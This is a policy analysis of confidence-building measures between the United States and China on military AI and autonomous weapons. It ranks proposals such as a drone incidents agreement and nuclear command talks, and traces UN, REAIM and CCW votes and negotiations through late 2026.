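When one warship cuts across another's bow, both crews can see and film it, but outsiders cannot observe software in the same way. If the United States said that a drone had hit a Chinese ship because of a fault, China would have only the American word for it, and a fault would be a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack. Even American engineers might need days to find the cause.

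The 1972 agreement partly avoids this problem because it set rules for how ships behaved, regardless of what their captains were thinking. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, propose a similar approach to new military technology, with informal rules about risky actions instead of limits on capabilities. For example, compliance with a rule that drones keep away from crewed ships can be checked without inspecting the drones' software. Artificial intelligence that advises commanders is harder to cover with such rules, because outsiders see nothing of a program that recommends targets at a headquarters until someone acts on its advice.

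Rules about behaviour are also open to the same complaint that Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi made about American principles. Kühn and Williams acknowledge that somebody has to decide which conduct is responsible, and that informal arrangements tend to favour powerful states. So China would probably have to help write the rules from the start.

### Whether confidence led to treaties

During the Cold War, some small confidence-building measures and major arms treaties came so close together that the treaties did not simply follow from trust the measures had built. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. The hotline could hardly have built much trust in seven weeks, and fear after the Cuban missile crisis more likely led to both agreements. In 1972 the superpowers signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before the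 treaty that first limited their missile defences. They had been negotiating those limits since 1969.

The Stockholm agreement is a better example of confidence-building that may have helped lead to arms limits. The Soviet Union accepted inspections there in September 1986, and the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, signed in December 1987, relied on much more intrusive ones. But Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy broadly at the time. Darilek, who thought well of these measures, believed they had made crises more stable but not that they had caused the political changes.

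Confidence-building measures can also outlast the limits they were supposed to lead to. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes. Decades of missile launch notifications did not save the treaty, but Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reports that the two countries still exchange them under a 1988 agreement. China has a similar agreement with Russia.

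Kühn and Williams hope that informal measures can serve as a bridge until formal limits become possible again. The Cold War record supports a modest version of this. Measures such as Stockholm's gave officials working procedures and familiar counterparts, which made a treaty easier to write once leaders wanted one, but did not make leaders want one. Since 1998 the United States and China have set up hotlines, annual meetings and rules for military encounters without agreeing to limit any weapons, so the case for similar measures on AI is stronger if it rests on the accidents they might prevent.

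## The confidence-building measures that have been proposed

Most of the measures that analysts have proposed for military AI adapt Cold War arrangements. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) doubted that these arrangements would work unchanged, because militaries had no combat experience with the technology and could not be sure how it would alter the unwritten rules of war. They hoped that talks would help militaries learn faster.

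A few months later, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published a long list of possible measures in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They gave the drawbacks of each and endorsed none. Later writers have mostly made these measures more specific.

### Sisson's method for choosing what to govern

Governments cannot negotiate about every military use of AI at once, so Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution suggested how the United States and China could decide where to begin. She wrote the opening essay in the collection that Xiao contributed to, and all the contributors take part in a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

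Sisson divides a crisis involving military AI into four phases:

- Initiation: a technical failure or a government's decision starts the crisis.
- Action: the other country sees what the AI-enabled system does.
- Effect: people die, or the system damages equipment, infrastructure or the environment.
- Response: the harmed country limits the damage, fights back or retaliates, perhaps with AI systems that can also fail.

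A technical failure may be an error that engineers can identify, an error they cannot explain, or natural interference with a signal. A government can start a crisis by disrupting or destroying something deliberately, by accident, or through an unauthorized act.

The two countries would then rank the possible causes and responses. They could rank them by risk, meaning an event's probability multiplied by its seriousness, but nobody has the data to estimate the probabilities. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system might cause a crisis, though this would miss the unforeseeable ones. Or they could start with the systems closest to military use and revise the order as the technology develops. With any of these methods, they would also have to decide how much weight to give civilian harm.

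The method used to set priorities can change the agenda. A negotiator who counts scenarios would probably start with uncrewed patrol boats, which could meet foreign ships every week. One who gives most weight to how severe the consequences could be would start with software that helps detect a nuclear attack, because one false alarm could lead to millions of deaths.

Sisson saw no reason to trust one way of ranking more than the others. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua replied that ranking by readiness was perhaps the most practical, but could miss an immature technology that suddenly came into use. Sun preferred to deal with mature systems first while monitoring the rest. The method cannot settle such disagreements, but it requires each side to state its standard. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* used a similar two-country format in September 2026, with an American and a Chinese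 author discussing acceptable uses of AI in national security.

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, pointed out in reply to Sisson that military and civilian networks can contain the same software. To prove what its systems do, a country might have to open them to foreign inspection, which would expose weaknesses and invite spying. Under most of the proposals, governments would therefore describe their practices or follow visible rules.

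### Exchanging review and test procedures

Horowitz and Scharre suggested that governments publish how they test military AI without revealing what a particular weapon can do. The United States already takes this approach to legal reviews of weapons, encouraging other countries to carry them out without sharing its own reviews of specific weapons. Kahl proposed that the two governments directly exchange testing principles and documents about their processes, "not code", for AI in surveillance, command systems and weapons.

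China would have to reveal more than the United States, which would reveal little because its Directive 3000.09 is already public. Analysts knew of no Chinese counterpart in 2020, so China might have to explain, for example, who retests a target-recognition program after an update and who can refuse to let it into service.

But if the exchange works, it may help a rival build better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre thought each government would have to judge whether a rival's AI was more dangerous when it was reliable or unreliable. Unreliable AI is probably more dangerous in peacetime, because an accident could start a conflict nobody wanted, but in a war American commanders would rather face Chinese drones that failed. High-level descriptions of procedure reduce this problem because they contain little an engineer could copy.

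They also provide limited reassurance. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, warns that an AI system can behave unexpectedly even when its developers have been open about its purpose. Sun therefore proposes that militaries log errors by type, such as a drone misidentifying a target, and Kahl proposes that the two countries agree on a common list of failure types. The two countries could then compare kinds of failure without sharing the logs.

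In May 2024 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) asked delegates from a range of countries to score possible measures from 1 to 4 on political acceptability and on expected impact. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that sharing good testing practice scored 3.5 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. Publishing information about legal reviews scored 3.0 for acceptability, while paying to train other countries' reviewers scored 3.3, so the delegates seem to have been readier to help others than to explain their own reviews. Puscas does not name the countries and warns that a larger group might have answered differently.

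### Shared test standards

Horowitz and Scharre also proposed international standards for testing military AI, which could build on civilian ones, because two militaries can describe their tests honestly and still have very different ideas of a good test. The American and Chinese navies might agree, for example, that before leaving home waters, an uncrewed boat must pass collision-avoidance tests in heavy rain, in crowded waters and with its radio link cut.

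Each side would have to reveal what standard it considers adequate and might have to delay a weapon that failed its tests. Neither could check whether the other had run them. Horowitz and Scharre expected both the gains and the drawbacks to be small. They also suggested joint civilian research on AI safety, comparing it to the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, in which an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit.

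China is likely to ask who writes the standards. If the Pentagon and its allies write them and then invite China to sign, they will confirm Zhu and Su's complaint about American "soft rules". Joint drafting would take longer but avoid that problem. Xiao lists safety principles and best practices among the "low-sensitivity areas" where the two countries could cooperate once each had made clear which subjects it would not discuss. In the UNIDIR survey, talks among national experts on safety terms and standards scored 3.1 for acceptability, and a new international body for the same purpose scored 2.8.

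### Notice of exercises and deployments

Kahl proposes that each military notify the other before a peacetime exercise with AI-enabled systems, such as a drone swarm, and afterwards share what it learned about safety. Sun would also have each side give notice of deployments and report after operations.

A useful notice would need to give the dates, the area and the kind of craft involved, but not the mission or the software. Both militaries would lose some surprise, and each would reveal where the other could send its intelligence ships.

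It is hard to say which exercises would count. European governments in the 1980s could set a threshold in troops or tanks, but Kahl expects militaries to put AI into almost everything, so a rule about "AI-enabled" exercises could eventually cover every exercise. It would be simpler to count uncrewed vessels and aircraft, however autonomous they are, because outsiders can see them.

If the US Navy told Beijing about each drone patrol in disputed waters near China, it might seem to be asking permission. A notice addressed to all countries, like an ordinary warning to shipping, would give China the same information without implying that Beijing had a right to approve the patrol.

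### An incidents agreement for uncrewed vessels and aircraft

Horowitz and Scharre's most ambitious idea was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would set rules for how uncrewed craft behave near foreign forces, mainly at sea and in the air. It could also cover notice of deployments in disputed areas, consultations between the two militaries and a hotline. It would not have to be legally binding.

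Besides the 1972 naval agreement, Horowitz and Scharre looked to prize law, which began in the 12th century and regulated the capture of ships in wartime. It set rules for which ships captains could attack, how they should mark their own and how they should protect captured crews. Captains at sea had to act largely on their own, as an autonomous boat must when it loses its radio link.

The best rules are ones that a country would hurt itself by breaking. An army that kills soldiers who surrender, for example, gives enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the end. By contrast, submarines in the First World War had to surface to obey prize law, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A rule that drones must stay far from foreign warships could fail in the same way if a navy bought its drones to follow those ships closely.

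A country could also announce its own rules without an agreement. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a government warning that its autonomous ship will shoot back if someone shoots at it. If every country's drones followed this rule, none would fire first unless it mistook something like a flare for gunfire, which could start a fight. Kahl instead asks both countries to promise that a human will authorize any use of weapons in routine encounters. That would prevent the mistake, but a drone that had lost its radio link could not defend itself. Negotiators would have to choose between the two rules, or limit automatic fire to protecting crewed ships.

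Kahl also wants agreed ways to verify voices and text on official channels, so that officers do not mistake an AI-generated imitation for a foreign commander.

China may object that such an agreement, like earlier safety rules, would make American patrols near its coast easier. Analysts have also done little detailed work on an agreement. Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether one was feasible, according to its *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. After a workshop for the project, one participant thought people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before.

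### Signals that a system is autonomous

Horowitz and Scharre suggested marking autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. A captain who meets an unfamiliar boat would behave differently if its markings showed that nobody was on board. Pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show a rival the missiles underneath.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the idea, since a navy can paint a false marking on a boat but a pilot cannot show missiles the aircraft is not carrying. A navy might mark a crewed vessel as autonomous to hide its crew, or leave an autonomous one unmarked because rivals hesitate to seize a ship that may have people aboard. For the markings to be reliable, honest marking would have to benefit the country that did it, perhaps by giving its drones the protection of the incidents agreement.

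Horowitz and Scharre also worried that people could misunderstand even honest signals. A boat may steer itself but need an operator's approval to fire, and its operator may change the settings during a patrol. Operators have sometimes misunderstood the automation in their own equipment, and foreign crews would probably do worse. A signal that nobody is on board would be less informative than a scale of autonomy but harder to misread.

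### Areas closed to autonomous systems

The two countries could also keep autonomous systems out of certain places. Horowitz and Scharre mention demilitarized zones, airliner routes, disputed areas, and other countries' exclusive economic zones. Compliance would be fairly easy to observe if the ban covered all uncrewed craft, but not if it covered only autonomous ones, because they look the same as remotely controlled craft.

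Governments would find it hardest to agree to keep drones out of the places where accidents are most dangerous, because withdrawing them might weaken a territorial claim or a claim to freedom of navigation. Banning drones from other countries' exclusive economic zones would favour China near its own coast, where American forces patrol. But China would also have to keep its drones out of the undisputed parts of the Japanese and Philippine zones, which might make the ban less attractive to Beijing.

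Airliner routes would be the easiest place to start, since neither government gains from endangering civilian aircraft. For disputed areas, the two governments could use an idea Kühn and Williams take from the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow cut their short-range nuclear weapons through separate but related announcements. Each country could announce that it was keeping its drones out of an area for safety reasons, without signing anything about who owns the area.

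### Working-level talks on AI in nuclear operations

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (CNAS, May 2026) calls for experts from both governments to work out how to apply the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, and for the talks to cover conventional weapons too. In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions but did not explain how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Working-level officials could work out those details.

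The experts could start with two proposals from Horowitz and Scharre. Nuclear powers could promise not to build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. They could also agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers or submarines that are meant to return. This second ban would not cover missiles. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre knew of no country that deployed such craft, so countries would give up less by agreeing to a ban then than after someone had built them.

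Kahl also suggested that both countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts from a Track II dialogue warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

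Serious talks would touch on some of the most secret parts of both militaries, such as how software filters radar data before a commander sees it. A government may also have reason to automate if it doubts its weapons would survive a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that a government confident it can retaliate has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. What China will promise may therefore depend partly on how safe it thinks its missiles are.

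The promises would also be hard to check. In an interview for the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Sheena Greitens said that any use of AI in nuclear command was "really hard to verify". Horowitz and Scharre were less worried, because a country that has its own reasons for keeping humans in control of its weapons loses little if a rival cheats. That seems right for launch decisions, but not for Kahl's pledge, since a hidden breach could blind a country's warning system.

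Stokes and Remler acknowledge that critics expect such talks to accommodate Beijing and to restrict the United States more than China. They accept that China has a poor record of keeping agreements, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. But they think the United States is in a good position to talk because it already has a policy on military AI.

### A hypothetical collision between two uncrewed vessels

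Stokes and Remler ask what would happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with another's. As a hypothetical example, two uncrewed patrol boats, one American and one Chinese, approach each other head-on in the South China Sea at 2 a.m. The American boat turns right, as the rules at sea require. Heavy rain has interfered with the Chinese boat's sensors, so it turns left and hits the American boat. Both boats stop transmitting.

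The table compares what might happen with and without three measures: advance notice of uncrewed patrols, a radio signal showing that a boat has no crew, and an incidents agreement. The agreement requires a standard message within an hour, lets each navy recover its own boat, and keeps warships two nautical miles from the other side's damaged craft.

| Time | Without the measures | With the measures |
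|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | Each navy knows that it has lost a boat near a foreign vessel, but not whether that vessel had a crew | Both navies expected uncrewed patrols, and the last signals show that nobody was aboard |
| 3 a.m. | American officers suspect ramming and send a destroyer; China sees it coming and sends a frigate | Both still send ships, but they also exchange the positions, courses and last commands of the boats |
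| 5 a.m. | The frigate arrives first and takes the American boat in tow; the destroyer's captain demands it back | The frigate recovers the Chinese boat and keeps two miles from the American one |
| 8 a.m. | Washington calls the tow theft, and Beijing calls the patrol an intrusion | Both governments announce an accident between uncrewed boats |
| 2 p.m. | Fighters from both countries circle over the ships | The destroyer has recovered the American boat, and both ships are leaving |
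| Next day | Chinese engineers find the sensor fault, but officials have already blamed the Americans | Chinese engineers find the fault, and the navy can report it at the next review |

Without the measures, the tow is more dangerous than the collision because it brings two crewed warships into a dispute over property. The rule on recovery would therefore probably help the most. The notice and the radio signal help earlier by removing the fear that someone has died.

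China might not send the message, given its record with hotlines. The other measures would still help, because the navies would have agreed on the rules and given notice before the collision. None of the three measures would have prevented the collision, but a shared standard requiring tests in heavy rain might have.

Suppose instead that the Chinese boat rammed the American one on purpose. China could use the standard message to claim a sensor fault, and the Americans might believe it. An article in Lawfare argues that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence, and easier still when there are no agreed rules to cite. With an agreement, American officers could at least compare the reported course with their own radar records, and point to a pattern if China claimed the same fault again.

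### The measures ranked by cost and effect

The ranking below starts with the measures that seem to offer the most safety relative to what each government would have to give up. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody has tried most of these measures.

| Rank | Measure | Cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incidents agreement | Moderate: limits how drones may operate | High for accidents at sea and in the air |
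| 2 | Notice of exercises and deployments | Low to moderate: some loss of surprise | Moderate |
| 3 | Working-level nuclear talks | Low to begin, high if they reach secret details | Uncertain, but the danger is the greatest |
| 4 | Exchange of review and test procedures | Low for the United States, moderate for China | Modest and slow |
| 5 | Shared test standards | Low | Modest, and hard to check |
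| 6 | Signals of autonomy | Low in money, with some risk of deception | Small without an incidents agreement |
| 7 | Closed areas | High wherever countries dispute territory | High locally, but agreement is unlikely |

The incidents agreement comes first because it covers encounters that could happen often and each side can see whether the other complies. Giving notice is easier, but it ranks second because it does little once something has gone wrong. The nuclear talks come third, even though they address the most serious danger, because a false warning is probably much rarer than a collision and neither side could check most of what the other said.

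The UNIDIR survey supports parts of this order. Talks between militaries about situations that could escalate scored 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact. Agreements on specific high-risk uses had the highest impact score, 3.6, but scored only 3.2 for acceptability. A code of conduct for autonomous weapons, the closest item to an incidents agreement, scored lower than both, at 3.0 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. Puscas suggests that some countries may have disliked it because they want a treaty and fear weakening their position in Geneva.

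### From bilateral measures to the UN expert group

The November 2026 review conference extended the GGE's Geneva talks by two years, so the group can use whatever the United States and China learn from such measures in 2027 and 2028. The group has listed confidence-building as a topic before, but Puscas found that governments had not discussed in detail what such measures for AI should contain. The two countries could give the group terms, reporting forms and testing practices.

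Defining terms is the easiest place to start. Experts from both countries have written parallel glossaries, including Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and Kahl wants the governments to define terms such as "accidental/unauthorized disruption of function". Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe decided in 2013 to share lists of their national cybersecurity terms and later try to agree on one glossary. Disagreement over definitions need not stop practical work, since countries developed confidence-building measures for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon was.

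If the two navies used a form to announce drone patrols or report accidents, it could become a model for other countries. The GGE's December 2025 draft encouraged governments to exchange information about legal reviews, and a common form would make their answers easier to compare. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to submit regular reports, but many send nothing or make mistakes, sometimes because they lack trained staff but more often because they are unwilling. Scientific advances have also threatened to make the convention's forms outdated. A form for AI should therefore be short, and the GGE would need a way to revise it.

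The most useful contribution on testing might be to settle which software updates require a new test, a question related to France's point about reviewing modified weapons. If American and Chinese officials could agree on an answer, they could present it as a joint paper in 2027, and the group could include it in its recommendations in 2028. Support from both countries would remove two possible vetoes, though Russia could still object.

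Countries that want a treaty may suspect that the United States and China are offering reporting forms instead. The ten governments that proposed a roadmap towards a new protocol in 2022 said confidence-building measures should not replace binding rules, and Pakistan took the same position in 2023. Britain preferred voluntary measures and said that even a treaty would need such measures to work in practice. The two positions are compatible if the group negotiates binding rules and reporting forms at the same time.

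Some delegates at the UNIDIR workshop feared that small groups would develop their own standards and then find it "impossible" to spread them. Others replied that confidence-building measures have usually been agreements between rivals, often bilateral ones. The United States and China could reduce the risk by showing their drafts to other countries before settling the wording.

The GGE also covers only autonomous weapons, so it is the wrong place to discuss nuclear warning systems or software that advises commanders. Delegates gave the lowest scores in the survey to a separate UN group on confidence-building for AI (2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact). In July 2026 the head of UNIDIR called for pragmatic dialogue on AI in warfare while global rules were stalled (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Dialogue on nuclear systems will probably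 have to take place among the nuclear powers.

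## Whether each government's votes and signatures match what it says

In November 2023 the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly held its first vote on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, which resists a treaty on these weapons, voted yes, and China, which says it wants to ban them, abstained, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). Two years later the United States voted no and China abstained again. The US no vote is probably the only one of the four that could have been predicted from the governments' stated positions.

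None of the texts in the table is legally binding, so a government gives up little by supporting one. A refusal is more informative than support, because the government accepts some embarrassment to avoid even a political commitment.

| Text | For, against, abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAWS, 2023 (committee) | 164, 5, 8 | Yes | Abstained |
| LAWS, 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Presumably yes | Abstained |
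| LAWS, 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | No | Abstained |
| LAWS, 2026 | 163 for | Unclear | Unclear |
| Military AI, 2024 | 159, 2, 5 | Yes | Presumably yes |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | No | Yes |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | No | Did not vote no |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 endorsers by March 2024 | Author | Not endorsed |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 endorsers | Endorsed | Endorsed |
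| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 endorsers | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 endorsers | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |

Resolutions go to the committee in the autumn and usually to the full Assembly in December. The two totals differ because some delegations miss one of the votes. In December 2023, the Assembly adopted the LAWS resolution by only 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. For 2024, Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) names every state that opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States is on neither list, so it presumably voted yes. The 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It is so close to the earlier totals that it doesn't show whether either government changed its vote.

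The UN library's entry for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists China and Russia as additional sponsors. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained.

### Why the United States changed its vote

The early American votes for the LAWS resolutions conceded less than they appear to. Human Rights Watch reports that the 2024 text contained no mandate to negotiate a treaty because a few states, notably the United States, "vigorously opposed" one. The Assembly instead called informal consultations in New York. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* reports that the Assembly also affirmed that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with it. That is nearly the American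 position, so the Biden administration could support the resolution without conceding anything.

The US position on military AI changed more sharply. The United States supported the first resolution in 2024 but opposed the next one in 2025, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The new resolution called only for a three-day meeting of states in 2026 to exchange views and consider next steps, and for a summary by the UN's disarmament office, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

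The US delegation said in its *Explanation of vote* that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that the resolution would lead to a global regime with central control over the technology and American forces. The delegation argued that the United States was already the "gold standard" for military AI because its military had been the first to issue a policy on autonomous weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. It said it would still welcome talks with other countries outside the UN.

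An American delegation cited the Pentagon's principles while turning down a multilateral meeting, which is the best evidence so far for the retired Chinese officers' suspicion. But the same principles were already in force a year earlier, when the United States voted yes. The main difference was the president, and Klare links the new vote to Donald Trump's call for American "global dominance" in AI and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls would hold back their models.

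The vote was also part of a wider US retreat from UN disarmament texts. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, list resolutions that the committee had recently approved without a vote, but on which the United States forced a vote that autumn and then voted no. These resolutions dealt with an arms race in outer space, environmental norms, and the link between disarmament and development. The United States was also the only country to oppose the resolution on the nuclear test ban treaty. Its vote on military AI is therefore weaker evidence of its views on AI than it would be if it were an isolated case.

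The American fear about where the meeting might lead had some basis. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that most states at the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva wanted a new UN process on military AI, and that many favoured a working group open to every member state. Such a group would make recommendations, however, and would not control any country's military. The United States did not attend the exchanges. Earlier in the year it had opposed a discussion of emerging technologies in the UN Disarmament Commission, which could then meet only informally, to discuss its own working methods.

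The offer to talk outside the UN has produced little. According to Just Security, Washington has suspended its work on the Political Declaration, although the declaration had gained considerable support among like-minded countries. The objections in the explanation of vote do not apply to the declaration, because it was an American initiative with no legal force and no UN role.

### Why China keeps abstaining

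A plausible reason for China's first two abstentions is that it wanted to keep the discussion of LAWS in Geneva, under the CCW. It may therefore have disliked the Assembly's 2023 request for a report on the subject from the UN secretary-general, and the New York consultations the Assembly arranged in 2024. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China told the Assembly's committee in October 2025 that the CCW was "the most appropriate forum" for discussing LAWS.

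The 2025 abstention is harder to explain that way. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) records that the Assembly asked the CCW's own parties to complete the expert group's work "with a view to future negotiations". China may have thought the reference to negotiations premature, since it supports a binding instrument only "when the conditions are mature". If so, it was unwilling to endorse even the prospect of negotiating the treaty it says it wants.

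A preference for the CCW would also explain why China treats military AI differently from autonomous weapons. The CCW's expert group covers only autonomous weapons, so a UN process on military AI takes little away from it. China voted for the 2025 resolution, attended the June exchanges and supported a new UN process. Just Security reports that China also used the exchanges to accuse the United States, which was absent, of weak oversight of its AI companies.

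A less flattering explanation for China's loyalty to the CCW is that it has a veto there. Just Security says many major military powers want to keep talks on autonomous weapons there for this reason. It expects China to be cautious about anything that would quickly constrain its military advantages, despite its public support for a binding instrument.

### The vote on AI in nuclear command

In December 2025 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. It demanded human control and oversight of the systems states use to command and communicate with their nuclear forces, including any that contain AI.

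The United States, Britain and France all voted no, although all three have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. Their votes are weak evidence that any of them has changed its position, because they may have objected to the text's scope or to its reference to the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons. The text covers entire communications systems as well as the decision to launch.

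Whatever the reason, the vote was awkward for Washington because the United States rejected a resolution calling for human control a year after Biden had affirmed it with Xi. Russia and North Korea were also among the nine opponents, but China was not. The United Nations summary lists the opponents but not the 44 countries that abstained, so it does not show whether China supported the resolution.

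### Why neither power signed at A Coruña

The REAIM summits let governments discuss military AI without the UN's procedures. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action in The Hague in 2023. The next year the United States endorsed the Seoul text and China did not. Geopolitechs reports that 85 states took part in the A Coruña summit in February 2026 and 35 signed the declaration, with neither the United States nor China among the signatories.

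The American objection to UN control cannot explain this refusal, because REAIM is not a UN process. Jin Liang, the *Beijing Daily* reporter, offers several other motives. Jin writes that Washington wants to keep its technological lead and its freedom to deploy AI quickly, that it gains from staying vague about autonomous weapons, and that it would rather write rules with its allies than with China. The last motive does not explain the refusal at A Coruña well, because the summit was a good opportunity to write rules with allies. The Netherlands and South Korea, both American allies, had started the summits, and Spain, another ally, hosted this one.

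The simpler explanation is that the Trump administration did not want to make a new promise about military AI, even a weak one. The defence secretary had ordered an "AI-first" force a month earlier. This explanation is an inference from timing, but it also fits the suspension of the Political Declaration.

Jin attributes China's refusal to the vague wording and to its wish to catch up. The official Chinese account of the summit is more diplomatic, with Li Chijiang calling for the UN to play "its due role" and for standards based on broad consensus. That suggests China saw the summit text as a poor substitute for a universal one, although it had accepted a similar substitute in 2023.

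Jin adds two reasons that apply to both countries. Military AI is so secret that neither could check whether the other was keeping its promises, and the declaration was too general to deal with dangers such as a misjudgement in battle. The second reason undercuts the first, because a rival gains little by cheating on a declaration that is too general to restrict much.

Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Just Security notes that Washington has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role, so the United States could still sign there.

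### The expert group's report

The CCW was still the only forum where both governments discussed autonomous weapons with other countries. Its expert group finished its report on 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a text by 128 countries that defined these weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

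Løvold, a treaty supporter who writes for a Lex International newsletter, called the report "heavily watered-down". He describes the United States and Russia gradually weakening the text. His account fits Austria's complaint about last-minute changes, though Austria did not name the delegations responsible.

The dispute behind the wording was partly legal. In 2025 most states had endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", according to Bruun and colleagues. Austria and Pakistan argued that humanitarian law already requires such control. The United States considered it useful guidance for complying with the law, but not a legal duty in itself. If the Americans are right, a commander who ignores the guidance has not necessarily broken the law. A government with this view has good reason to resist any sentence that sounds like an obligation, whether or not it wants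 to delay a treaty.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday, 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. Secretary-General Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 countries in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

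Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. The main proposal was to negotiate one by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to do it in a year. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted 98 supporters, though Jurist says that figure includes states only open to negotiating a protocol.

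Løvold followed the proposal through the rest of the week:

- Thursday evening: all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed. The alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", and the alternative to "protocol" was "instrument or instruments".
- Friday afternoon: a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate". Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
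- Friday night: the supporters of a treaty made one concession after another. The text became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then lost the presumption.
- About 2 a.m. on Saturday: states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The draft no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
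- About 3.30 a.m.: "elaborate" replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappeared.

Russia had reportedly objected to both parts of the 2 a.m. text. Delegates heard that its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The final decision gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument. The parties will decide its legal status only after it is drafted.

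Jurist reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the outcome an "empty agreement". Løvold concluded that governments serious about the problem would have to work outside the CCW.

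The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one because the group now has to write the instrument itself, not only its elements. The loss of "negotiate" may also matter less than the long night suggests, since under the consensus rule Russia or the United States could have refused a binding text just as easily at the end of formal negotiations. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" was probably the larger concession, because those words would have fixed part of the content in advance. Without them, the group could spend two years on an instrument that mostly restates existing law and encourages good practice.

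### What China did in Geneva

Accounts of the conference barely mention China. Neither Løvold nor Jurist mentions a Chinese objection to the treaty proposal or a Chinese speech in favour of it. Delegates settled the wording behind closed doors, so China may have said much that was not made public.

Even complete silence from China would be hard to interpret. When decisions need consensus, one country can block a proposal, and a second objector only shares the blame. China might have been willing to accept a protocol by 2028 but seen no point in saying so once Russia had refused, or it might have disliked the idea and been glad to let Russia take the criticism.

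The same problem applies to the United States to a lesser degree. Jurist reports that it argued for voluntary norms during the conference, and Løvold blames both it and Russia in the headline. But every specific refusal Løvold describes from the last night came from Russia. The United States might have accepted the 2 a.m. text, which committed nobody to a binding treaty, if Russia had.

China's conduct is easier to judge where it could not rely on another state to block a measure. Russia cannot veto an Assembly resolution, and China still abstained in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 CCW parties that were ready to move towards negotiations based on the expert group's draft. The statement did not even specify that the result should be legally binding. Bruun and colleagues list neither China nor the United States among the 42.

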